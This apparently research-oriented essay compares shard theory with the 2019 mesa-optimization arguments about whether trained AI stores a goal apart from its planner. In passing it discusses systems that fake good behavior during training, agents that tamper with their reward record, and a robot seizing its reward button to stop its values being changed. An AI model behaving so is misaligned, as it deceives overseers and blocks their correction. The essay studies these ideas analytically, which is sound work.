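# Shard-theory objections to separating an AI's goals from its planning ability

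## What it means to separate a goal from a planner

AI safety researchers disagree about how a trained AI system would come to have a goal and where in the system that goal would be. One side expects training to produce a general ability to plan and a separate specification of what to plan for, because this is a compact way to act well in varied situations. Proponents of shard theory instead expect training to produce many influences on decisions, each active in contexts like those that shaped it. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could find a system's goal, read it, or replace it.

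A neural network turns an input into an output using a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. When the input is what an agent observes and the output is what it does, the rule that the network computes is the agent's policy. Training starts with weights that do nothing useful and changes them by gradient descent, which calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would improve a score, moves all the weights a little in the improving direction, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from reward, a number that the training process uses to adjust the policy's weights. Actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely in similar situations. This procedure doesn't require the network to receive the reward as an input or to represent it in any way.

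A policy may contain a world model, a planner, both or neither. A world model predicts the results of an action. A planner finds actions or plans that lead to a given end, typically by running candidates through the world model and comparing the predicted results.

### A route finder and a set of habits

A navigation program has a map, a search procedure and a field for the destination. It uses the same map and search whether someone enters the airport or the hospital. A commuter who drives home by habit turns left at the church, goes straight past the bank and turns right at the school. These habits lead from the office to one house, without a map or a comparison of routes. If the family moves, the program needs only a new address, but the commuter has to relearn the habits turn by turn, and no single turn contains the location of the house. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*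 (Drummond and Niv, 2020) uses nearly the same example. People who have moved can plan a new way home, but they may turn toward the old address when a friend is talking to them.

Reinforcement learning has an exact counterpart to these habits. A "model-free" learner estimates the total future reward to expect from each action in each situation, and corrects the estimate after every try. Choosing then takes little computation, because the learner just takes the action with the highest estimate. But it stores only the total, not the parts that make it up. As Drummond and Niv explain, the portion due to one outcome can't be separated from the rest, so news that the outcome has lost its value doesn't change the estimate until new experience corrects it. A "model-based" learner keeps the map and the value of each outcome, so it can replan at once.

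Psychologists built a test on this difference. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call an action goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. In the standard experiment, rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unappealing, for instance by injecting the rats with lithium chloride after they eat, which makes them ill. When the rats get the lever back, it delivers no food, so their pressing can reflect only what they learned earlier. Moderately trained rats press much less, whereas extensively trained rats keep pressing. In an experiment by Balleine and colleagues, described by Drummond and Niv, hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain. When tested full, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain far less, so habit seems to have governed the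 lever press and a goal the chain pull.

### Three properties that often go together

A system that "separates its goal from its planning" can be one that fits any of at least three descriptions. It may have a reusable planner, which can serve many different goals. It may store its goal apart from that planner, in a goal slot whose content can be changed to direct the same planner toward a different goal. Or it may have one goal that all its planning serves, rather than many that compete or take turns. A factored policy is one that divides into a planner and a separately stored goal, whether that goal is simple or compound.

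The image of a slot comes from Joe Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, part of a longer report on AI systems that might fake good behavior during training. Carlsmith observes that people discussing AI goals tend to assume a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine", which consists of the world model, instrumental reasoning and other capabilities. Carlsmith considers it a very open question how far trained networks have this structure.

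People are the obvious example of a reusable planner without much of the other two properties. Most adults can do a decent job of an unfamiliar task. Yet someone may not want cookies until they see the jar, and a trader may act on gut feeling all day without calculating what goal it serves. People's goals also seem entangled with their abilities. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. One is a soft-hearted animal advocate who will give the wages to animal charities, and the other is a man who simply enjoys the work. The advocate would probably do the job worse because compassion would divert their attention and slow their work, so giving this person a new goal also changes the planner.

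The properties come apart in other directions too. The commuter's habits lead to one place, but involve no planner and no stored destination. The reverse case, a stored goal with no search, exists in reinforcement learning under the name of the successor representation. The learner keeps a vector *r* with the reward of each state, and a matrix *M* recording how much it expects to visit each state later on, starting from any other, with distant visits counting for less. The value of a state *x* is then a weighted sum:

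V(x) = Σ_y M(x, y) · r(y)

In the successor representation, *r* acts something like a replaceable goal. *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals handle several kinds of reward, points out that a change to *r* revalues every state immediately. This involves no comparison of plans. But *M* is rather rigid, because it describes the world as the old policy moved through it. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that the successor representation therefore copes with changed outcomes but adapts poorly when the paths between states change.

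A system can also have many goals and still store them separately from its planner. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that knows the best path for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best path for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two behaviors might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals before planning. A system with a slot for its goals can do this by using a compound goal, but a system with only a learned tendency for each situation has to blend the tendencies, and the result may not make sense for either goal.

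All three properties come in degrees. A planner can serve more or fewer kinds of task, and the many influences on behavior can agree more or less often. How separately a goal is stored depends on how much else has to change when the goal does. For example, the chess program Stockfish, which came up in the discussion under an essay by John Wentworth, combines a search that could serve any objective with heuristics built specifically for winning. If its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but its method of evaluating positions would be of little use and its endgame table would probably need to be recomputed.

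### Why behavior cannot settle the matter

It is hard to tell which kind of system one is looking at from its behavior alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that repeated failure may come from lack of skill rather than lack of a goal, and that a system with unwanted goals could behave well for as long as that was useful to it. In their experiments, GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in small grid mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward it. We can't tell from the moves alone whether the model had a weak second goal, had a habit about keys, or made errors in planning for its only goal.

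More observation would help with such puzzles, but only up to a limit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer could infer from knowing an agent's whole policy, meaning its action in every situation. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each state, and here it represents what the agent wants. The paper defines a planner *p* as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, even one that serves the reward badly. The planner includes all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

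Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner returns π for every reward function. So an observer who assumes nothing about the agent's rationality cannot rule out any goal.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object, and find three degenerate pairs that do very well on it:

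- the indifferent planner just mentioned, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes whatever action pays most immediately, with a reward function that pays 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- the same greedy pair with both signs flipped, so that the planner picks the lowest number and the reward function is negative.

If a pair fits the policy, running its planner on its reward function reproduces the policy, so the pair cannot be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. Each of the three degenerate pairs is that description plus a short wrapper, so all three are close to the minimum length. Adding running time to the measure of simplicity does not make the inference work.

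It is less certain that the right pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, arguing that a sensible account of a human has to say which departures from the best action are biases and how large each one is, and people disagree about that. Their argument leaves open the possibility that the right pair, though very complex, is still the shortest way to produce behavior that is itself very complex. Even then, simplicity would favor the right pair over the degenerate ones by only a few bits.

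The sign flip is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. Suppose a delivery robot is several corridors away from a kitchen, a library and a garage, and *R* pays 1 for reaching the kitchen, 0 for the library and −1 for the garage. A perfect maximizer of *R* goes to the kitchen. A perfect minimizer of −*R* takes the same route to the kitchen, because −*R* gives the kitchen the lowest score. These two pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behavior in every building, and their descriptions are almost the same length, but their reward functions rank the destinations in opposite orders.

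People infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what sane behavior looks like, which they did not get from observation. Those assumptions may fit a neural network badly. However, the result limits only what an outside observer can infer, and it leaves open which program training produces in the weights.

### Changing the goal from inside

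If the dispute is about internal structure, the natural test is to change the supposed goal inside the system and leave everything else alone. The system is retargetable if it then pursues the new goal as well as it pursued the old one. Each version of the robot below starts out walking to the kitchen. Someone then overwrites its stored reward function with one that assigns 1 to reaching the library, 0 to the kitchen and −1 to the garage.

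| Planner | Stored reward function | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead, maximizes | *R* | Kitchen | Library |
| Looks ahead, minimizes | −*R* | Kitchen | Garage |
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| Greedy, one step ahead | Pays for each habitual move | Kitchen | No direction, since no first move pays anything |

No observer could tell the four robots apart before the edit, but each does something different after it. Only the maximizer has a goal slot in the plain sense. The rat experiments follow the same logic, with an injection instead of an edit. They rely on the assumption that the illness changed how much the rats valued the food and little else.

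The parts of a real network aren't labeled, which makes the test's results harder to interpret. A failed edit may mean that no slot exists, or that the researcher changed the wrong numbers. A successful edit can also mislead, because a robot that now mistakes the library for the kitchen will walk to the library even though its goal hasn't changed. The result is more convincing if the robot pursues a new goal competently over many steps and around unfamiliar obstacles.

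*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), the essay that prompted the Stockfish example, proposes using such an edit as a safety method. With good enough tools for reading networks, developers would find the system's internal concept for what they want, find its search process, and point the search at that concept. They would no longer have to train a goal into the system indirectly and hope that the right one forms, though they would still have to choose a good target. The plan works only if the system has a retargetable search process. If its goals are spread through thousands of context-dependent influences, it has no single setting to read or replace. Carlsmith expects that changing what such a system pursues would take broader changes to its heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention.

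Wentworth suggests that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous. Carlsmith is less reassured, because humans are messy in this way too and still seek power. A system could also be highly capable and have no goal of its own, like a route finder with no destination entered. It would plan well for whatever goal a user supplied, and would have no goal between requests.

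## The 2019 argument that compression favors a planner with a goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a neural network would learn to search for good actions by itself, and gave two main reasons to expect it. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective that the system represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. If training produces a network that is an optimizer, they call it a "mesa-optimizer".

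This definition includes both inner search and something to search for, so accepting it means accepting a planner and some kind of goal. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Their two reasons are easy to confuse. The diversity argument is that search handles varied situations well, so a limited amount of training achieves more if it goes toward building a searcher. The compression argument is that a search procedure is a short way to write down a complicated policy. Only the compression argument assumes that training favors short programs, but it could apply even when training contains only one task.

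### How far a training budget stretches

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum amount of optimization. They measure optimization in bits, following Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measure depends on how many of the available options are at least as good as the one chosen. Picking one of the best four policies out of 1,024 counts as 8 bits, because it takes eight halvings to get from 1,024 down to 4.

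Training can find good actions in advance, by adjusting the weights until the network has good habits for every situation. Or the network can do some of this work on the spot, by comparing actions in its current situation. Yudkowsky noticed the same split in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers designed it once, but it had to search again in every game. In tic-tac-toe, a few rules give perfect play, so searching during play would add nothing. The best chess and Go programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, and Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would have to learn something similar.

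They turn this into a toy model. An environment consists of *N* instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training supplies *P* bits of optimization in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The trained network contributes a further *x* bits by searching each time it runs, and *f*(*x*) is the number of bits that training has to spend to build a network capable of that much search. The rest of the budget, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into tuning the network's habits, and training has to divide it among the *N* instances. The *x* bits of search need no dividing, because the network can apply all of them to whichever instance it faces. If training settles on the amount of search that gives the most optimization per instance, that amount is

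x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

where "argmax" means the value of *x* that makes the bracket largest, and *f*(*x*) can't exceed *P*.

The paper does not specify *f*. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so that each extra bit of search takes more of the budget than the one before. The bracket is then largest at *x* = *N*/2, if the budget allows it.

| Instances (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x**) | Cost of building it | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total with no inner search |
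|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 400 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With 100 instances, the ideal amount of search would be 50 bits, but building it would take 2,500 bits of training, so the whole budget goes into search and produces only about 31.6 bits. Inner search supplies a twentieth of the optimization with 10 instances, more than half with 40, and all of it with 100. These numbers depend on the invented formula for how much training search requires. For any smoothly rising formula of this kind, the general rule is to add search until one more bit would take *N* bits of training. More instances therefore justify search that takes more training to build.

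The argument depends most on the assumption that the instances have nothing in common. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also posted this part of the paper on a forum, as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, and a commenter there pointed to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that did well on many tasks with a single policy for predicting text. Suppose that, because of this kind of sharing, a tenth of all tuning helps in every instance, and training has to divide only the remaining nine tenths. With the model's other numbers unchanged, the best amount of search for 100 instances drops from 31.6 bits to about 4.6, and it never exceeds 5 however many instances there are. In the original model, inner search is the only thing training can produce that helps in every instance. If some habits also help in every instance, diversity alone doesn't make search dominate.

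Another objection in the comments was that *f*(*x*) shouldn't be the same for every environment, because efficient search usually exploits the structure of a particular problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if the links run one way and never form a loop. The authors agreed that the difficulty of building a search system would vary somewhat between environments, but they thought the model would still hold as long as the amount of optimization needed varied more.

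The commenters also disagreed about how well learned heuristics could play chess. One thought a large enough bundle of them could play it well, and expected AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, to remain very good without its tree search. Another replied that AlphaZero without the search was probably at about International Master level, which is strong but not superhuman, and that its network might already be doing some search internally. AlphaZero could also search using the exact rules of the game. Developers of systems for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft didn't use that kind of search, and seem to have got most of their results from trained heuristics.

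Heuristics look hopeless in some artificial games. A commenter proposed one in which players take turns adding a letter to a string, a cryptographic function scrambles the string after every move, and a single bit of the final string decides the winner. Good moves follow no pattern that a player could learn, so the only way to find them is to look ahead. The defender of heuristics accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them. This seems to me the right place to leave the disagreement, because the diversity argument is strong for tasks whose instances share little, and nobody had a measure of how much the instances of real tasks share.

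### Counting bits in a maze

The compression argument assumes that training tends to favor simpler policies. If a task demands complicated behavior, training should therefore favor a policy that compresses that behavior. Search is one way to do this, because the weights only need to encode a method for finding good actions, not the actions themselves. The 2019 paper gives the example of a single long maze. A list of every turn takes many bits, whereas a general maze solver takes few, so a strong enough preference for short programs might produce a network that can solve all mazes after training on just one. John Wentworth later restated this argument, and Hubinger called search "a form of compression" in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

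In a ten-by-ten maze, for example, a policy like the commuter's habits stores one move for each of the 100 cells. There are four possible moves, so each takes 2 bits, and a full table for one destination takes 200 bits. A planner needs a map instead, which takes 180 bits, one for each place where a wall could separate two neighboring cells. Suppose the search program takes another 1,000 bits.

| Destinations | Tables of moves | Search program and map |
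|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 bits | 1,180 bits |
| 5 | 1,000 bits | 1,180 bits |
| 6 | 1,200 bits | 1,180 bits |
| 100 | 20,000 bits | 1,180 bits |

The planner is shorter when there are six or more destinations, and it is shorter by a factor of about 17 when the policy has to reach every cell.

However, a program can avoid search without storing a separate table for each destination. In a maze without loops, the tables for two neighboring destinations differ in only two cells, so a program could store one table and a list of changes. That could push the break-even point well past six. An even shorter program follows the right-hand wall until it reaches the destination. In a maze without loops, this rule visits every cell in fewer than 200 steps, without using a map or comparing routes. It does worse than the planner only if the reward depends on arriving quickly. A compact policy is therefore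 not always a planner, and how well the policy has to perform matters as much as how short it is.

The calculation also treats the destination as a 7-bit input supplied each time, not as part of the program. So it favors a retargetable planner and doesn't show that the weights would store one fixed goal. If the policy only ever had to reach one cell of this maze, a planner with that goal built in would take 1,187 bits, and the table would still take 200.

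A stored goal does better when the mazes vary and the destination stays the same. Suppose the policy sees the walls of a new maze each time and must always reach the bottom right corner. The planner no longer has to store a map, so with its 7-bit goal it takes 1,007 bits. A table for each maze still takes 200 bits, so the planner is again shorter from six mazes on, but now its goal is in the weights. Compression pressure favors storing whatever stays constant during training and taking the rest from the input. It also somewhat favors keeping a stored goal in one place, since a program that uses the goal at several points can store it once and refer to it. That saves very little when the goal takes 7 bits, but it could save a lot when the goal is complicated.

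The 2019 paper and shard theory agree that the stored goal need not match the reward. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network that heads for doors and a network that heads for red things earn equal reward, and Hubinger and colleagues expect simplicity to favor whichever goal has the shorter description. They compare this with evolution. Hunger and pain are easy to specify because they relate directly to what the body senses, whereas a desire to spread one's genes would have required an inborn model of DNA.

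A network can also save bits by getting part of its goal from its surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of network. In the first, training has shaped the network's own objective to match the reward. The second learns from its input what training rewards, as a fact about the world. It doesn't have to store a full description of the rewarded objective, so a preference for short programs might favor it. Its own goal could be a pointer to that outside information, or it could have a different goal and score well for now because it predicts that this will advance that goal.

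### Why training might not find the short program

Hubinger explained on AXRP that an optimizer is much smaller than a lookup table but slower, because it has to generate and compare options every time, while the table gives its answer almost at once. The 2019 paper therefore predicts that a penalty on running time would favor heuristics that training has worked out in advance. It adds that developers at the time spent far more computation on training a network than on running it, which also favored heuristics. Critics later emphasized how much computation search needs at runtime.

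The paper offers a conjecture, which it calls speculative, that the smallest circuit able to solve a problem never contains an optimizer. A few months later, Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave a reason to doubt it. Some tasks require learning from new data, such as classifying an image when the training examples are part of the question. A table of answers grows with every new problem while a learning procedure stays the same size, so with enough problems even the smallest circuit would have to learn as it runs. A commenter replied that the fastest program would already contain the results of any search. That seems right for a short list of known problems but much less plausible for an enormous one, so the effect of a time penalty again depends on how diverse the problems are.

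Training must also be able to reach the planner through small steps that each improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may need a large portion of its parts before it improves performance. For instance, a way of comparing plans is useless without predictions to compare. The toy model can represent part of this problem. If any search requires a fixed 400 bits on top of *x*², compression favors inner search only when there are more than 40 instances. But the model still lets training add the 400 bits before they bring any benefit, and a process that follows immediate improvement may never do that.

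Deep learning also lacks a bottleneck that evolution had. Evolution selects DNA, which guides the growth of the brain. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Hubinger and colleagues think this "information funnel" pushed evolution toward compact designs, possibly including search. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. This difference weakens the analogy with human evolution, which is otherwise the best example of an optimization process producing planners.

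Deep learning has other pressures toward simplicity. Developers often penalize large weights, a network of limited size can't store everything, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. But a function that is simple in this sense may not be short when written as a program. When asked on the AXRP podcast in what language optimizers are simple, Hubinger said he didn't know, and that there were no really strong results on whether search is simple for a neural network.

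A later experiment comes close to the maze calculation and makes this gap look important. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to memorize a large graph link by link. The graph had many long branches from one root. The researchers also showed the network complete paths to the tips of some branches. When they named the tip of another branch, whose full path had never appeared in training, the network produced the route from the root. Like the planner in the maze, it had the map in its weights and received the destination as input.

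The network doesn't seem to have searched, however. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that it had arranged the graph's points in an internal space according to how far apart they were, even points that had never appeared together. Following a chain of links then became more like a single step of navigation. The network formed this arrangement even when a plain list of links would have taken no more space, and in some cases would have been simpler. In a smaller model, the researchers traced the effect to ordinary gradient training, without any pressure for compactness. The experiment is a problem for the compression argument because training didn't pick the solution for being shorter, and the solution could serve new destinations without comparing routes.

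The effect of diversity has better support. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on mixtures of prediction tasks, such as estimating the contents of an urn from a series of draws. Networks trained on few different urns behaved as if they had memorized them, while networks trained on many used a general method that also worked on new urns. A trade-off between each strategy's accuracy and its complexity predicted the switch very well. But at intermediate levels of diversity, networks that had used the general method switched to memorization when trained longer. The general method is also only a statistical estimate, so the result supports a link between diversity and general methods but leaves open whether the method would be a planner.

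Even a network with a general ability to plan might not keep its goal separate. A commenter on the forum post expected future systems to have broad abilities that they could use in new domains, but not "two clean parts", an objective and a set of capabilities. Like Carlsmith, the commenter gave the example of people, who may change their main goal partway through life. Asked whether such a system would be more efficient than one with two clean parts, the commenter suspected it would, mainly because humans and animals seem to have turned out that way.

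## How reinforcement could build many context-bound influences

Shard theory is about what each reward does to the network during training, whereas the compression argument is about which finished policy would be shortest. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the theory in 2022, mainly in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays they wrote with colleagues. Even after writing a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning, Turner had believed that trained agents try to maximize their reward.

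The best-known essay in the series, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), rejects that belief. Turner argues that a trained agent probably won't want reward for its own sake, or at least not mainly. He also argues that a reward function is a schedule for strengthening some ways of acting, not a statement of how good each outcome is. For example, a dog trainer may give a treat for slightly raised paws, as a step toward teaching the dog to stand, without caring about the raised paws themselves.

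The same two roles of reward also create a problem for theories of natural agents. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people. Whatever it corresponds to has to be simple enough to match innate signals, but it should also be something that people value at a basic level and try to achieve.

### One update, worked through

Turner's essay deals with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and the training process then gives reward *R*. The simplest of these methods, called REINFORCE, changes the weights θ by

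Δθ = α · R · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and the ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The developers choose the step size α, which is a small number. The reward sets how far the weights move, but it is not an input to the policy.

Take an agent in a maze that can go forward or turn back. Its policy weighs two features: *x*₁ is 1 if cheese is in view ahead, and *x*₂ is 1 if the path to the corner is open. Otherwise they are 0. The policy adds up the weights of the active features and goes forward with probability

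p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

For this policy, the update after going forward works out to

Δw_i = α · R · (1 − p) · x_i

Both weights start at 0, so *p* is 0.5. The agent sees cheese and an open path, goes forward, reaches the cheese and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.1, each weight gains 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. Any inactive feature has *x* = 0, so its weight doesn't change. The reward was for getting cheese, but the corner's influence grew exactly as much as the cheese's.

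If the cheese always lies in the corner, the two weights stay equal. After 100 rewarded steps, each weight is about 1.45, and the policy goes forward 95% of the time when both features are active. If it then reaches an open path with no cheese in view, it still goes forward 81% of the time.

The plain rule would never correct this, because a reward of zero produces no change. Practical versions usually subtract the expected reward from the actual one. If the expected reward was 0.8, a trip to an empty corner lowers the corner's weight by about 0.015 and leaves the cheese's weight unchanged. So training can separate the two influences only if it includes situations where the cheese is not in the corner.

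Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, picks out one claim from the shard literature: a network contains many largely independent influences, most of them inactive at any moment. Each active influence would raise the scores of the actions it favors, and the network would add the scores together and turn them into probabilities. Lang did not know whether real policy networks work like this and thought researchers should look inside them to find out. Turner and others later looked inside a network trained to find cheese in mazes.

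The example also shows why Turner had to correct the essay in November 2022. The original version said that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. But when both weights were 0, neither feature affected the choice, and both weights still rose. If the cheese had started with a weight of 0.3 and the corner with −0.3, the probability would again be 0.5 and both weights would rise by 0.05, even though the corner had made going forward less likely. The update moves weights in whatever direction makes the action more likely, whether or not they contributed to it. In the corrected version, Turner says only that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

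Turner still suspects that training more easily builds on concepts the network already has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves can easily learn to run from large furry animals after a frightening encounter with a bear. Turner's suspicion seems plausible, but it is a further claim about how networks learn and doesn't follow from the update rule.

Longer chains of behavior can form in the same way. Many training methods add a critic, a second learned function that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. These methods strengthen actions that lead to situations the critic rates highly. Suppose a robot earns reward when trash lands in a can. It first learns to let go of trash above the can. The critic then learns to rate holding trash near the can highly, so training strengthens carrying trash there, and later picking it up. Lang compares the result to a forest,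 in which each tree grows outward from a rewarded event and each branch is an action that leads one step closer to that event. The trained robot looks as if it plans to tidy the room, though each action may depend only on the situation in front of it.

A policy with two weights is too small to contain a planner, so this arithmetic can't show that training won't produce one. In a large network, the same update adjusts every weight that affects the action, including any the network has begun to use to compare plans.

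### The robot and the reward button

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. To explain why training might not produce one, Turner replaces the word "reward", which sounds pleasant, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses the cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen whatever directs the robot toward trash. Later the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Turner sees no reason for it to do so, because pressing the button would make it press more often in future, and nothing in its training has made it want that.

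The robot even has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and puts less trash away. Turner thinks people usually avoid "wireheading", or stimulating their own reward directly, because they don't want to become someone who no longer cares about their dog. Pope added that the robot might still take control of the button to stop anyone from changing what the robot wants.

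These last arguments work only if the robot can predict how an action would change its own later choices and judges the result by what it wants now. That requires a planner and goals for the planner to serve, so the argument that capable agents will refuse to wirehead fits a factored policy at least as well as it fits a collection of habits.

Textbook theorems prove that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, but Turner argues that these theorems don't apply to real agents. In value iteration, for example, the algorithm estimates how good each state is and repeatedly passes those estimates back to neighboring states. If a drug on the other side of the world brought enormous reward, its value would eventually spread back to the agent's current state, and the agent would set off to get it. But an agent that learns from experience would first have to try the drug,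 and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The theorems are also only about what an agent does, and an agent with good enough habits could collect the most reward without wanting it.

One objection is that an untrained agent might happen to think that putting trash away will bring reward, and training would then strengthen that thought. Turner replies that if the trash is in a blue room, one could just as well worry that the agent will learn to put trash away for the sake of blue walls. This is a good answer for a robot that begins with random weights and no concept of reward, but a poor one for a language model, which has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's essay acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model would change the picture in ways Turner had not tried to analyze. In 2025 Turner accepted that such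 a model may already have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, and dropped the argument that reward-seeking could not get started early. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether language models do come to aim at reward.

### Does selecting for reward produce a desire for it?

A common objection is that training selects policies for high reward, so it should produce policies that aim at reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning fails for evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but didn't make this the main aim of most people.

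A single counterexample refutes the general rule that selecting for something produces agents that aim at it. But it doesn't show how often the rule fails in machine learning, which lacks evolution's information funnel. Pope contributed "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI" to the same series. The two essays are compatible because a counterexample to a general rule needn't resemble the case at hand. For the same reason, Turner's reply leaves open how likely reward-seeking is.

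Turner's more useful reply is that, as with the red doors in the maze, training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always goes with reward, such as reaching the goal. An agent that aims at reward therefore has no advantage over one that aims at the goal.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who summarized and assessed shard theory in December 2022, thought this advantage would appear as training became broader. Redness might predict reward in the maze, but it won't help with writing sonnets. Suppose that 20 simple cues perfectly predict reward in one task, and that half of the remaining cues fail with each new kind of task. After five more kinds of task, fewer than one cue is left on average. Reward itself predicts reward perfectly in every task, so Chan expected training to favor policies that represent it directly.

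However, the goal "do the task I was given" also survives every round of training as long as the rewards are accurate. Turner makes nearly the same point, that broad training selects equally strongly for doing the rewarded activities. An agent that aims at reward does better only where the scoring is wrong, for instance where a program passes its tests without working. Chan's argument is therefore strongest when training is broad and the scoring is often wrong.

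Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, pointed out to Chan that developers don't want agents to exploit mistakes in the reward and will change the training if they see this happening. Chan answered that developers have to judge by some measure of their own. If they stop training when this second measure looks good, the whole process selects for doing well on both the reward and the second measure, which may share some mistakes.

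Selection is also limited to what the agent has done. In the discussion of Chan's assessment, Turner imagined a glitch in StarCraft that awards AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, a million points for a sequence of 300 precise actions. The policy with the most reward would use the glitch, but the program will almost certainly never stumble on it, so no update will favor using it. Lang thinks this protection could fail if developers strongly encourage exploration. An agent that knows how it is trained might become curious about the place where its reward is recorded, try changing it, and get an enormous update in favor of doing so again. Lang's story requires eight steps to happen, but none seems far-fetched.

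Turner concedes that if an agent learns many tasks, thinking about reward may help in all of them, so every task strengthens it. A structure that is useful only for mazes is strengthened only by training on mazes. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with one feature of its own and one feature that they all share, and the agent takes one rewarded step in each. Under the update rule, the shared feature ends up with a weight of about 0.45, while the task-specific features end up with between 0.04 and 0.05 each.

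The shared feature in this calculation could be a general ability to compare plans rather than a thought about reward. If such an ability helps in every task, every task will strengthen it, so broad training favors shared machinery even on shard theory's own account of learning. This is close to Hubinger and colleagues' diversity argument. However, the planning ability must already exist in some weak form before training can strengthen it.

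In the same discussion, Turner estimated about a 2–5% chance that an agent would decide mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that it would give reward at least some weight for its own sake.

### From grabbing juice to bidding on plans

The claim that agents may not want reward doesn't explain what they will want. *The shard theory of human values* (Pope and Turner, September 2022) proposes an answer for people. It assumes that the brain's cortex starts out roughly random, that the brain learns to predict what it will sense, and that it also learns by reinforcement from fixed circuits that give reward for things like the taste of sugar.

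When a baby drinks juice, the sugar triggers reward, and the brain strengthens whatever would make the baby do the same thing in similar situations. At first this could produce little more than a reflex to grab a visible juice pouch. Meanwhile, predictive learning builds a world model that comes to include a concept of juice. The reinforced influence attaches to that concept, so it can now respond to juice the baby only remembers or expects, and it favors actions that the world model predicts will lead to juice. Pope and Turner call this influence a juice shard. They prefer "shard" to "value" because most people wouldn't list donuts among their values, even if donuts affect what they do.

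The baby may also have shards for toys and for the company of adults, and it can't carry out all the plans they favor at once. Pope and Turner describe how the baby settles on a plan as a kind of bidding. When the juice shard is active, it acts in ways that made plans leading to juice more likely in the past. For example, it might bring a memory of drinking juice to the baby's attention, if this has tended to make the baby go and get some. A baby whose shards keep overruling each other may turn back and forth between an adult and a bottle and get neither. Lang explains that reinforcement should gradually remove such reversals, because they are bad for every shard involved.

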